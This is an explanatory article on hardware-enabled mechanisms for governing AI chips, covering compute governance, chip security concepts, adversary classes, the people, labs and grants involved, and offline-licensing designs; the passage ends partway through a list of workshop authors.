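# Hardware security engineers and AI governance researchers designing chip mechanisms together

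## What are chip governance mechanisms, and why does their design need two professions?

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature in an AI chip or related hardware that helps verify or enforce a rule about how that hardware is used. A government could use one to check that exported chips have stayed with the buyer, or that a company has truthfully reported its largest AI projects. Two states could use one to check each other's compliance with a treaty. Most designs are still proposals or prototypes. Designing them takes both hardware security engineers, who know how people build and break chip protections, and governance researchers, who work on the laws, agreements and institutions that the mechanism has to serve. Since 2024, the two groups have come to work on the same designs through workshops, joint papers, hires and grants.

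### AI chips as a point of control

In this field, an AI chip means a high-end processor for data centres. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images and AI researchers adopted around 2010 to 2012. Developers need these chips above all for training, the most computation-heavy part of development, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as typical for a leading developer in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

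*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for governing AI through these chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold from a buyer and an inspector can count. Very few firms can make them, and a large cluster draws so much power that outsiders can detect it.

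Later figures support this. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the world's AI chips equal more than 15 million H100s and need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of that capacity. Epoch AI also estimates that five technology companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. O'Gara and colleagues point out that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chip production in 2023, so a rule about them could leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

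Governments have already based AI rules on computing power. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, also based reporting duties on computing power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that both relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

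The United States has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but buyers elsewhere can divert chips there after the sale. One smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, describes this case and argues that officials apply blanket controls because they have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip after export or what the holder does with it.

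### Familiar precedents

Technology that enforces rules inside a device is already common. Security hardware in an iPhone blocks apps that Apple has not approved. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use a small security chip in the player's computer to catch cheats. The grant-maker Longview Philanthropy notes that Nvidia has limited how fast some of its graphics cards can mine cryptocurrency, to keep them available for gamers. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its processors. In each case the maker set the rule, whereas a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) for governance would use similar techniques to enforce a rule from a regulator or a treaty.

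Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers described two such uses, verification and operating licences, in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the starting point for much of the later work. In verification, a chip's user makes a claim about a computation, such as its size or the dataset it used, and someone else can check the claim without seeing the user's secrets. An operating licence is a permission that the chip needs in order to work, and that the maker or a regulator renews periodically. Fist told Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, that developers might, for example, be able to deploy a model only after it had scored above some threshold in a safety test.

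O'Gara and colleagues count software updates that use a chip's existing security features as HEMs, so a HEM can work without new silicon. Their definition covers network cards and switches as well as AI chips. Their examples include location verification, which estimates where a chip is from how quickly it responds to distant servers, and offline licensing, in which a chip runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence.

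Government features in hardware also have a bad precedent. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but had a built-in back door for officials. Objections to its privacy risks and technical flaws kept it from wide adoption. CNAS contrasts it with Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, which protects the customer's data. Both are security hardware, but they differ in who can access which data, and people decided that before engineers designed the circuits.

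### The security concepts

Suppose a chip has to report how many operations it has performed, and the reader of the report does not trust the chip's owner. Engineers begin with a *threat model*, which states who might attack the system, with what access and resources, and what the defence has to protect. They then usually combine several standard parts into a design.

The chip holds a *signing key*, a secret number it uses to digitally sign messages. A verifier who already has the matching public key can confirm that a message came from that chip and that nobody altered it. The scheme fails if the owner can read the signing key, because another machine with a copy could sign false reports that appear to come from the chip.

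A valid signature does not make a report accurate if the software that produced it is faulty or has been altered. *Secure boot* checks the maker's signature on the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the device, when the chip powers up. If the check fails, the chip does not start. Without this check, an owner could install firmware that undercounts. *Attestation* reports the result to outsiders through a signed statement by the device about its identity, software or state.

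A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that prevents anyone, even the machine's owner, from reading or altering the code and data inside it during use. A developer could use one to show a regulator that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. Nvidia's H100 has a TEE. But commercial TEEs rest on assumptions that suit cloud customers. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that users must trust the manufacturer and trust whoever has physical access not to attack. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's older TEE.

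Attackers can sometimes work out a key indirectly through a *side channel*, an unintended leak such as the power a chip draws or the time a calculation takes. According to Ansari, attackers can carry out some of these attacks on small cryptographic circuits with commercially available equipment.

Attackers may also tamper with a chip physically, using tools such as drills and microscopes. *Tamper evidence*, such as a special seal, leaves signs of interference for an inspector to find. *Tamper response* makes the device act on the interference, for example by erasing its keys or disabling itself. O'Gara and colleagues call protection "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker has the means to defeat it, and "tamper-resistant" if defeating it is too expensive for some attackers but not all. They also explain why engineers cannot use existing designs as they are. Much of the research concerns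 smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and a sealed enclosure has to let that heat out. Even a tiny rate of false alarms could interrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips.

### Three classes of adversary

Chip security has mostly protected a user's secrets from outsiders. With a HEM the user may be the attacker, and has the hardware in hand for as long as the attack takes. How much protection is enough then depends on how badly the user wants to cheat and how much the user fears discovery. Aarne, Fist and Withers sorted the possibilities into three classes, which later authors have taken over:

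- A *minimal* adversary spends little on attacks and is very averse to discovery. Longview's example is a typical private company.
- A *covert* adversary will spend substantial resources to break a rule but still wants to avoid getting caught.
- An *overt* adversary, such as a hostile state, will spend very large sums and does not care who finds out.

Longview Philanthropy regards the covert class as the "sweet spot" for HEMs. In its view, other methods are enough to check on minimal adversaries, and overt adversaries will probably defeat any HEM, but a good chance of detection can deter a covert adversary from trying. This is a funder's judgement rather than a test result, and others have aimed for stronger protection. CNAS proposed starting with tamper evidence and working towards full tamper-proofing in later generations of chips. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), on a proposed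 rule-checking device for AI chips, sets a goal of robustness even against states.

Ansari divides attackers by their means instead, into companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states. A state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips individually makes no economic sense, so a back door planted during design or manufacture is the more serious danger. Even a state with excellent laboratories may behave as a covert adversary if it has signed a treaty and would face heavy consequences if exposed. Whether it would face them depends on inspections and penalties, which are outside the engineer's trade. The engineer still needs to know about them because they affect how much protection the chip needs. CNAS judged that tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors occasionally examine the hardware, and that stronger protection would reduce the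 need for inspections.

### One rule, two sets of questions

One possible rule for a chip mechanism to enforce is "no training run above a set size without permission". The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early note on the same rule-checking device, lists a limit on the size of training runs first among its possible uses. The rule is short, but neither profession can turn it into a working mechanism alone.

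The governance researcher has to settle who sets the limit and who may change it. The European threshold is 10^25 operations; the revoked US order used 10^26. According to a figure Ansari cites, the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, if only the largest training run reaches the limit today, the largest run three years later would use 64 times the limit. Someone must also define what counts as a training run. A developer could train a large model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller, nearly as capable model that stays under the limit.

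Designers must also consider who may see what information. A regulator might need only a total, while companies worry about trade secrets and armed forces about much more. Another decision is what should happen after a breach. The chip could send a report, slow down or stop, and the power to decide could lie with one government or with several acting together. O'Gara and colleagues call issuing licences primarily a policy question, though engineers can add options by designing licences that need more than one signatory.

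The engineer first chooses what to count. Floating-point operations match the wording of the law. Clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, are only a proxy for those operations but are easier to track and harder to falsify. Data transfers and energy use are also candidates. The H100 already has counters for several of these quantities, but its designers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined owner because firmware can access them.

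Deciding where to count operations is hard because the law limits a whole run, which is spread over many chips. If 10,000 chips share 10^25 operations equally, each one counts only 10^21, far below the limit, so somebody has to establish which chips worked together. Network cards and switches register only the devices directly connected to them. Management software covers the whole cluster, but the owner controls it and may be able to alter it easily.

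An owner might falsify the count by tampering with the meter, reusing an old licence or copying one licence to many chips. Serial numbers on licences and a fixed identity in each chip would block the last two methods. An owner could also hide a large run by splitting it into smaller jobs, and every report could still be true. Ansari cites a calculation that a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations, the size of the training run for the language model BLOOM, could pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22.

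Each profession's decisions change the problem the other has to solve. If lawmakers want to exempt everything except AI training, engineers need a way to distinguish training from other workloads. Software has done this with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. If the penalty is automatic shutdown, each false alarm disables a compliant user's chips. If each licence allows only a small amount of use, the regulator can intervene often, but the owner has to renew often, for perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips.

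### Where the idea came from

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made an early official attempt to turn such a rule into hardware. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) tightened the limits on chip exports and asked the public for technical solutions that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train powerful models. Chips with such a feature could then be exempted from the controls. In the bureau's example, a set of up to 256 AI chips would communicate freely among themselves, but their communication with anything outside the set would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would identify itself to the others with a signature from a key in tamper-proof hardware. The bureau wanted proposals that were hard to circumvent, with estimates of cost, time to market and demand.

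The whole policy in that example depends on its two numbers, which in turn depend on how AI developers train models. Newer training methods need far less communication between chips, and start-ups have used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would block the largest training runs and still permit legitimate scientific computing.

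*Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS (2024) produced with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, appeared on 8 January 2024, while the request was still open. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had extended the deadline to 17 January. The report proposed a hardened security module on every high-end AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. The report estimated that leading firms could achieve this with 18 months to four years of work. It also recommended a government working group with a technical panel from industry and academia, and prizes for people who find flaws in the security features of existing chips.

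The mechanisms were intended for export controls in the near term and international agreements in the longer term. In such agreements, neither side would trust the other's word or a chip the other had designed in secret. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* therefore called for designs that all parties can fully inspect.

Engineering has progressed more slowly than policy. In an April 2026 survey of 20 mechanisms, Ansari still repeated the 2024 estimate of development time and rated on-chip counting as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari traces part of the problem to the literature, saying that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write nearly all the governance papers and seldom examine whether anyone can build what they propose, while hardware security papers rarely cover governance. That is a little too sweeping, since O'Gara and colleagues include hardware security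 researchers. But the gap appears even in work meant to close it. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list translating governance goals into requirements as a separate open problem. In their guide for readers of different backgrounds, they suggest this problem only to specialists in applied machine learning, and direct hardware engineers to tamper protection and the verification of chip locations and workloads.

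## How are chip engineers brought into AI governance work?

Hardware engineers have entered AI governance through jobs at think tanks, affiliations with university groups, grants to their companies or laboratories, and short training fellowships. Private donors pay for much of this work, and government clients and investors pay for some. The field is small, and several people hold more than one of these positions.

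### Posts at think tanks

Gabriel Kulp, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on HEMs with Aidan O'Gara, has one of the best-documented careers. He was a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND, a US policy research organisation, and was affiliated with Oregon State University. An older profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in progress in AI. At RAND he worked on HEMs for export controls and on technical ways to verify agreements about AI, and he was starting to build and test prototypes of secure computing infrastructure.

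Kulp now runs Intelligence Security Laboratories (ISL), a Washington non-profit that develops security for the most sensitive AI data centres. ISL's entry at F4 Fund describes it as philanthropically funded and compares its approach to avionics or reactor control. The policy fellowship seems to have led to Kulp's hands-on work, so it did more than let an established chip engineer advise policy staff.

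RAND's fellowships typically last six months, with renewals for up to three years, and can be part-time. These terms come from *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, an AI-generated summary produced by its host website. US stipends range from $40,000 to $200,000, and the program accepts undergraduates through mid-career professionals. Fellows must be able to get a US or UK security clearance, which rules out many foreign engineers.

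RAND has also advertised a longer post, *Associate AI Security Resident*, a renewable three-year appointment for people with experience in hardware, firmware, software or security engineering. A resident leads projects, writes threat models for AI systems, builds software to test how well AI can hack, and briefs senior officials and executives. The salary is between $90,400 and $176,500, depending on grade. Candidates must be able to weigh policy options in light of technical facts, and they can submit either a writing sample or a code sample. But the job covers AI security in general, and RAND prefers but doesn't require familiarity with AI hardware, so it could easily go to someone who has never worked on a chip.

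Some of RAND's permanent scientists have also taken up chip questions. Daniel Gonzales, another of Kulp's co-authors, has a doctorate in theoretical physics and expertise in communications and electronic warfare. According to RAND's *Daniel Gonzales* page, he has studied mechanisms for controlling and locating AI chips and examines technology and policy for the Department of War and other agencies.

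Dominic Rizzo has a background in chip security, which RAND's posts do not require. In 2018 he founded OpenTitan at Google, and he led the project until its first design went to manufacture. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a *root of trust*, the small component on which a device's other security checks depend. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists him as a senior fellow working on attestation for advanced computing and on rules for export, certification and liability. He is also chief executive of ZeroRISC, which sells security products based on OpenTitan and, according to SecurityWeek, has raised $15 million from investors. The company gives him an income outside policy work, but it could also gain from rules that favour open-source security chips.

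The same think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, hosts a larger and looser group. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including chip providers, data centre operators, engineers and decision-makers at AI companies. They are writing a technical roadmap for protecting advanced AI development from hostile states. The group works on security rather than governance, but the two need many of the same components.

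There is less evidence that other think tanks hire engineers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which worked with CNAS on *Secure, Governable Chips*, lists a former Intel engineer, Severin Field, in *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026), but he worked on software frameworks for AI at Intel. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, hosts *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a detailed technical design. Neither MIRI nor CNAS seems to have advertised a job for a hardware engineer.

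### The Oxford lab

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford hosts the Hardware AI Governance Lab (HAIGL), which puts hardware security engineers and AI governance researchers under joint leadership. The lab plans to turn broad governance ideas into hardware designs and then into early feasibility prototypes. It also studies how states with little trust in each other could structure an agreement. One of the lab's conditions is that an agreement should not interrupt AI systems already in use, which limits engineers' use of shutdown as a penalty.

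Amro Awad and Robert Trager direct the lab, and Ben Harack, a co-founder, leads its research. The other 13 people the lab lists are affiliates: eight in research, three doctoral students and two faculty members. Rizzo is one of them. So are Aydin Aysu and James Petrie, who wrote the 2025 HEM paper with O'Gara and Kulp. Affiliates can have full-time jobs elsewhere, as Rizzo does, so the number of people listed is a poor measure of the lab's engineering time.

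In its public description, the lab calls itself newly established but gives no start date and names no funder. It expects to release its first "hardware governance design profile" in late 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems later. Its parent initiative has also published *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper on recording a cluster's network traffic. The paper leaves it to regulators to decide which workloads to allow.

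Oxford also trains people across the two fields. O'Gara is a doctoral student in its Department of Engineering Science, and Trager is one of his two supervisors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Aidan O'Gara* lists his earlier research on deception in language models and on loopholes in US chip export controls. Unlike Rizzo, who started in hardware, O'Gara came to it from AI research and policy.

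### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round

A grant lets engineers work on governance without leaving their company or university. In the second half of 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps donors choose projects, ran a round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), the proposed devices that would check an AI chip's work from inside a sealed enclosure. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) set these terms:

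- **Time.** Grantees were to build and document prototypes within 12 months. The fund could offer extra money for finishing by agreed earlier dates.
- **Maturity.** Components would typically start at technology readiness level (TRL) 2 to 4 and reach 6 or 7. On this scale, 1 is a basic idea and 9 is a system proven in use, so the fund wanted to go from early concepts and laboratory parts to working demonstrations.
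- **Publication.** Grantees had to release their results as open source by default. The fund allowed exceptions for parts such as tamper-evident seals, which might protect less well if attackers could study the design.
- **Eligibility.** Individuals and companies could apply from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Charities could also apply from elsewhere.

Applicants had to state what would count as success and when they would deliver it. Acceptable results included a filmed demonstration with the software and circuit diagrams, a published design, and a critique of an existing design.

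The fund had already decided much of what the engineers would work on. Its announcement listed the parts it wanted, such as a secure processor and a tamper detector, and gave examples of rules the parts should enforce, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Applicants could propose to attack the design or challenge its assumptions. But the fund excluded projects that did not address its technical requirements, so a governance researcher could not have won a grant just to work out what the rules should be.

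Four recommenders estimated how valuable more money would be to each applicant, and the donors chose how much to defer to each recommender. This method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so a grant does not mean that all four agreed on the project's merits. Only two, Matthew Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to be named publicly, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much hardware expertise the panel had.

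The donors were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI; and Blake Borgeson. Their total of $4.1 million slightly exceeded the $1–4 million that the fund had announced. These are the recommended grants, in thousands of dollars, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund published them:

| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
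|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | 1,094 | 0 | 135 | 1,229 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | 682 | 0 | 96 | 778 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | 547 | 0 | 17 | 564 |
| University of Southern California | 0 | 493 | 19 | 512 |
| TamperSec | 376 | 0 | 85 | 461 |
| Oregon State University | 0 | 254 | 17 | 271 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | 0 | 209 | 24 | 233 |
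| Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | 0 | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Center for AI Safety | 0 | 21 | 1 | 22 |

Three companies, Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec, received about 74% of the money, and university engineering projects about 25%. Tallinn's share went entirely to companies and FLI's entirely to universities and non-profits. The fund gave no reason for the split, though US charities face legal constraints on grants to businesses. It also warned that some grants might fall through, so the amounts paid may differ from the intended amounts in the table.

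### Two companies that hire engineers

TamperSec, which Jonathan Happel founded, makes enclosures that protect AI hardware from physical tampering. The enclosures could keep secrets in a chip or stop an owner from disabling a governance mechanism. In an undated notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, TamperSec advertised for two engineers and a business development lead. The electronic engineer would design sensor layers and networks of conductive traces that detect a break-in, then test them under heat and electromagnetic interference. The embedded systems engineer would write the firmware that reads those sensors.

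Base pay for the two engineering jobs ran from £45,000 to £70,000 in London and from $120,000 to $160,000 in San Francisco, plus stock options. At the San Francisco rates, the 2024 grant would cover about three engineers' base pay for a year. TamperSec asked for experience in circuit design or firmware but treated knowledge of secure hardware as a bonus, so an engineer from another branch of electronics could enter the field there and learn tamper detection on the job.

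Amodo Design, which received the largest single grant, is a general engineering company in Sheffield. Its job advertisement *Firmware Engineer* says the company was founded in 2023 and has doubled in size every year since. Its other projects include motors and a drone-mounted laser system for climate technology. Another version of the advertisement, with the same title, lists RAND, Oxford and the British research agency ARIA among the company's clients. It does not say what each client bought, but the list shows that a policy institute can hire an engineering firm for a project instead of recruiting its own engineers.

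Amodo also has an AI verification team. Amodo Design's *AI Verification* invites applications from firmware and electrical engineers, machine learning engineers, technical writers and governance researchers. The team builds proofs of concept and full prototypes on its own initiative, and advises governments and AI developers interested in verification. Amodo wants the mechanisms to exist whether or not it makes the final product. This route brings governance researchers into an engineering company, instead of bringing engineers into a think tank through a fellowship.

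### Longview Philanthropy's 2025 call

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had asked for parts of one proposed system. A few months later, Longview Philanthropy offered $2–10 million for a wider range of projects. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* stayed open until 6 June 2025 and named five kinds of work:

- designs and prototypes, including offline licensing and a comprehensive prototype of location verification
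- enclosures that owners could fit to existing Nvidia chips
- attempts to break old and new security mechanisms
- a dedicated organisation to build FlexHEGs
- workshops and conferences.

Longview wanted mechanisms that someone could put into use within one to five years, and it preferred firmware updates and add-on devices to new chips. It asked applicants which class of adversary their work would resist, which policy goal it would serve, and how the results would influence industry. The first application was at most 300 words, and Longview advised people to write it in under an hour. An engineer could not answer all of its questions from a knowledge of circuits alone, but Longview would then work with strong candidates on a research plan or introduce them to possible collaborators.

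Longview's workshop money was for people from hardware security, cryptography, AI safety, machine learning and government, which it called "fields that don't typically interact". Longview hoped they would criticise each other's designs and form teams that would not otherwise exist. It also considered funding contests in which some teams would build devices to limit the outflow of data and others would try to defeat those devices.

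The most ambitious item was the proposed *focused research organisation*, a temporary non-profit that works full-time on one technical goal. Longview suggested a first grant of $2–10 million. At the upper end, this grant would have equalled the maximum for the whole call. Longview hoped for working FlexHEGs within two to three years and looked for founders who had designed or manufactured complex, security-critical hardware in industry. It reasoned that the processor, firmware and enclosure depend on each other, so one team working in one place could solve their problems together.

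Longview Philanthropy has not published a list of the projects it chose. It later said on the Effective Altruism Forum that in 2025 it had directed more than $50 million across all its causes and had "helped catalyze" the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms. It sends reports on its private funds only to donors, partly so that those funds can support confidential projects. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the $2–10 million it spent or who received it.

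There is also no public sign that anyone founded the FlexHEG organisation. Kulp's ISL is also a non-profit that builds things, but its stated purpose is data centre security. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend public backing for either a focused research organisation or a programme like those of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Public money could support a larger effort than these grants, and would probably come with more disclosure than Longview's private funds.

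### Training fellowships

MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors for a few months. Kulp mentors a group in Washington that studies side channels in data centre hardware. In an earlier version of the project, MATS offered fellows a data centre GPU with an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. Fellows could run a language model and read the sensors from the same software notebook, so they could easily match a signal to the calculation that caused it.

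One suggested experiment concerned *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. If the chip's power draw or radio emissions reveal which experts were active, an eavesdropper might be able to guess the text. In governance, an inspector could use the same method to try to tell from outside what kind of work a chip is doing. MATS's *ISL* lists earlier fellows' papers on leaks from mixture-of-experts models, on identifying a GPU's workload through side channels, and on keeping records for verification without exposing private data.

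The earlier project did not require hardware experience. Applicants needed to know basic electronics, to have trained or fine-tuned a language model, and to have written a research paper, even for a class. The fellowship can thus teach a machine learning researcher the basics of hardware security. This is quicker than training a chip designer, but the researcher cannot replace one. Applicants to the current version need only one skill from a more specialised list, which includes GPU architecture, embedded systems and hardware security. The programme can also lead into policy work, as it did for Field, the former Intel engineer, who completed a MATS fellowship before going to IAPS.

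In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Naci Cankaya, another affiliate of the Oxford lab, appeals for people with networking, hardware or security backgrounds and describes the need as urgent.

### Time, independence and equipment

These arrangements take very different amounts of an engineer's time. An affiliate or part-time fellow can keep another job, while TamperSec wanted its engineers in the office full-time. Amodo's engineers usually spend two to eight months on a project, in teams of about four, and also support one or two smaller projects. That is long enough to build a prototype, but it may be too short to follow a mechanism through attacks, redesign and negotiation with the people who would use it. A three-year post at RAND or the organisation that Longview proposed would allow enough time for that.

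An engineer's independence depends partly on who chooses the research question. Kulp's MATS fellows pick their projects as a team from ideas that their mentor pitches, which they can rewrite first. RAND fellows may spend up to one day a week on client work, and the RAND centre on AI and security reports that it initiates much of its own research with donors' support. A note beside Kulp's name in the 2025 HEM paper by O'Gara and colleagues states that the views are his own and not those of RAND or its funders. An engineer at TamperSec is less independent, since the company's income depends on customers wanting enclosures.

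Much of this work is funded by donors who already consider HEMs promising, which could discourage an engineer from concluding that a mechanism will not work. Both grant rounds partly addressed this problem by offering money to people who would attack the designs. Longview also asked for tests whose results would convince observers without technical training. It has not named its grantees, so it is unknown whether it funded any such tests.

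Access to equipment is best documented at Amodo, which has its own workshop, and in Kulp's group, where fellows can use an instrumented GPU and request more equipment. Neither RAND's advertisement nor the Oxford lab's description mentions a hardware laboratory. Even well-equipped outside teams work on finished chips and need the manufacturer to change the silicon itself. Longview thought large chipmakers might design and produce any HEM that reached the market, so it asked outside researchers for proofs of concept, answers to specific technical questions, and products that chipmakers could buy.

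## What did the workshops and papers of 2024 produce?

The joint work of 2024 produced papers but no devices. RAND published a report on two possible mechanisms in January and held a workshop in April. A second workshop, in August, brought academic hardware security researchers together with machine learning and policy researchers, and led to a joint paper with ten authors. Offline licensing developed furthest, going from a general outline to a design, not yet built, for a circuit small enough to repeat 10,000 times on one chip by 2025.

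### RAND's licensing proposal and April workshop

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors, came out on 18 January 2024, a day after the Commerce Department's deadline for technical proposals. Its subtitle refers to 3A090 and 4A090, the export control categories for advanced chips and for computers that contain them. The paper looks for features that could justify exempting such products from the controls. According to RAND's abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper covers policy goals, likely threats, possible attacks and protections against them. It therefore combined policy with security analysis before either workshop took place.

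One of its two mechanisms was offline licensing, which O'Gara and colleagues divide into licences, meters and throttling actions. A regulator signs a digital licence for a set amount of work, and the owner loads it into the chip. The chip checks the signature, and a meter starts counting the work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence. A throttling action can also restrict a single function, such as memory transfers.

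Kulp and colleagues described what different meters on a chip could reveal about the work it is doing. Counts of arithmetic operations track the matrix multiplication that AI relies on. Traffic between chips suggests that a model spread across many chips is being trained or used, while traffic to the host computer can show that a developer is saving copies of a model during training. Energy use and clock cycles show only how busy the hardware is. A regulator who wants to limit training specifically therefore needs different meters from one who only wants to switch chips on or off.

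RAND's virtual workshop followed in April 2024. Thirteen experts from the AI and chip industries, civil society and government discussed four options.

### A version for chips already sold

The January reports from RAND and CNAS surveyed several mechanisms without specifying any in detail. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest licensing scheme that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Konstantin Pilz, a co-author of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had suggested looking for mechanisms that needed only new firmware. Kulp and Onni Aarne, who had written the earlier proposals, advised on the paper.

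In this design, each licence is a small signed file with a chip's device number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip handles it as follows:

1. After secure boot has checked the firmware, the chip looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the device number is its own, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is plausible. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
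3. If it finds no valid licence, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If the licence is valid, the chip permanently records the serial number, then adds the allowance to its meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for the next licence.

In step 4, the chip records the serial number before it releases the allowance. Otherwise, an owner could cut the power between the two actions and use the licence again.

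Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, enough to run a chip at one billion cycles per second for about 11.6 days. Petrie thought this scheme was probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip does not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Two years later, Ansari's survey found no working prototype of on-chip counting.

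The hardest part is keeping a record of which licences the chip has used. An owner can rewrite ordinary flash memory or restore an earlier copy of its contents. The record is safer in the chip's *eFuses*, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore. Chips already use them for *rollback protection*, which stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware that lacks the licensing check. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has rollback protection, so Petrie infers that it has suitable memory. Its spare capacity is unknown, but Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are unused.

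The number of spare fuses on a chip limits how often a regulator can issue licences. If a chip has 100 spare fuses for a five-year life and burns one per licence, each licence must last about 18 days on average. In an emergency, a regulator who stopped issuing licences might have to wait that long for a chip to halt, or longer if its owner had saved up licences. Restarts use up the fuses faster, because the chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off and must burn another fuse for a new licence.

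For chips without secure memory, Petrie suggested a different method. Each time the chip started, it would send the regulator a request containing a new random number, and the regulator would sign the request. An old approval would not match the new number, so the chip would not need a record of past licences, but it would have to contact the regulator at every start.

A firmware design is quick to distribute, but a single flaw can let attackers defeat it on every chip. In a technical critique of the RAND and CNAS reports published the same month, Rohlf (2024) compares such mechanisms to digital rights management, the software locks on films and games. If every chip contained the same memory error, an attacker who found it once could cheaply unlock them all. Rohlf wants the cost of an attack to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips, as it would if the attacker had to use custom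 equipment to extract a different key from each one.

Petrie also prioritized attacks that an owner could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips, and warned that one faulty firmware release could leave some chips open to attack indefinitely. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could sign firmware that lacks the licensing check, and an employee could insert a back door. Petrie recommended outside testers and rewards for people who report flaws.

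Rohlf accepts that dedicated circuits would be harder to defeat than firmware, but notes that they are difficult to update and that circuits on the chip itself take up area that could hold more processing cores. Rohlf also questions the CNAS comparison with the iPhone's Secure Enclave, which has largely withstood attack, because a government trying to get around export controls would spend far more than someone trying to unlock a phone.

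### The August workshop

The workshop of August 2024 added people whose main work is attacking and protecting hardware. The resulting paper, by O'Gara and colleagues, has three equal lead authors: Aidan O'Gara of Oxford, Kulp of RAND and Oregon State University, and Will Hodgkins of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. James Petrie gave the Future of Life Institute as affiliation. The other six were at universities:

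- Vincent Immler, Oregon State University
- Aydin Aysu, North Carolina State University
- Kanad Basu, University of Texas at Dallas
- Shivam Bhasin, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore
- Stjepan Picek, Radboud University in the Netherlands
- Ankur Srivastava, University of Maryland

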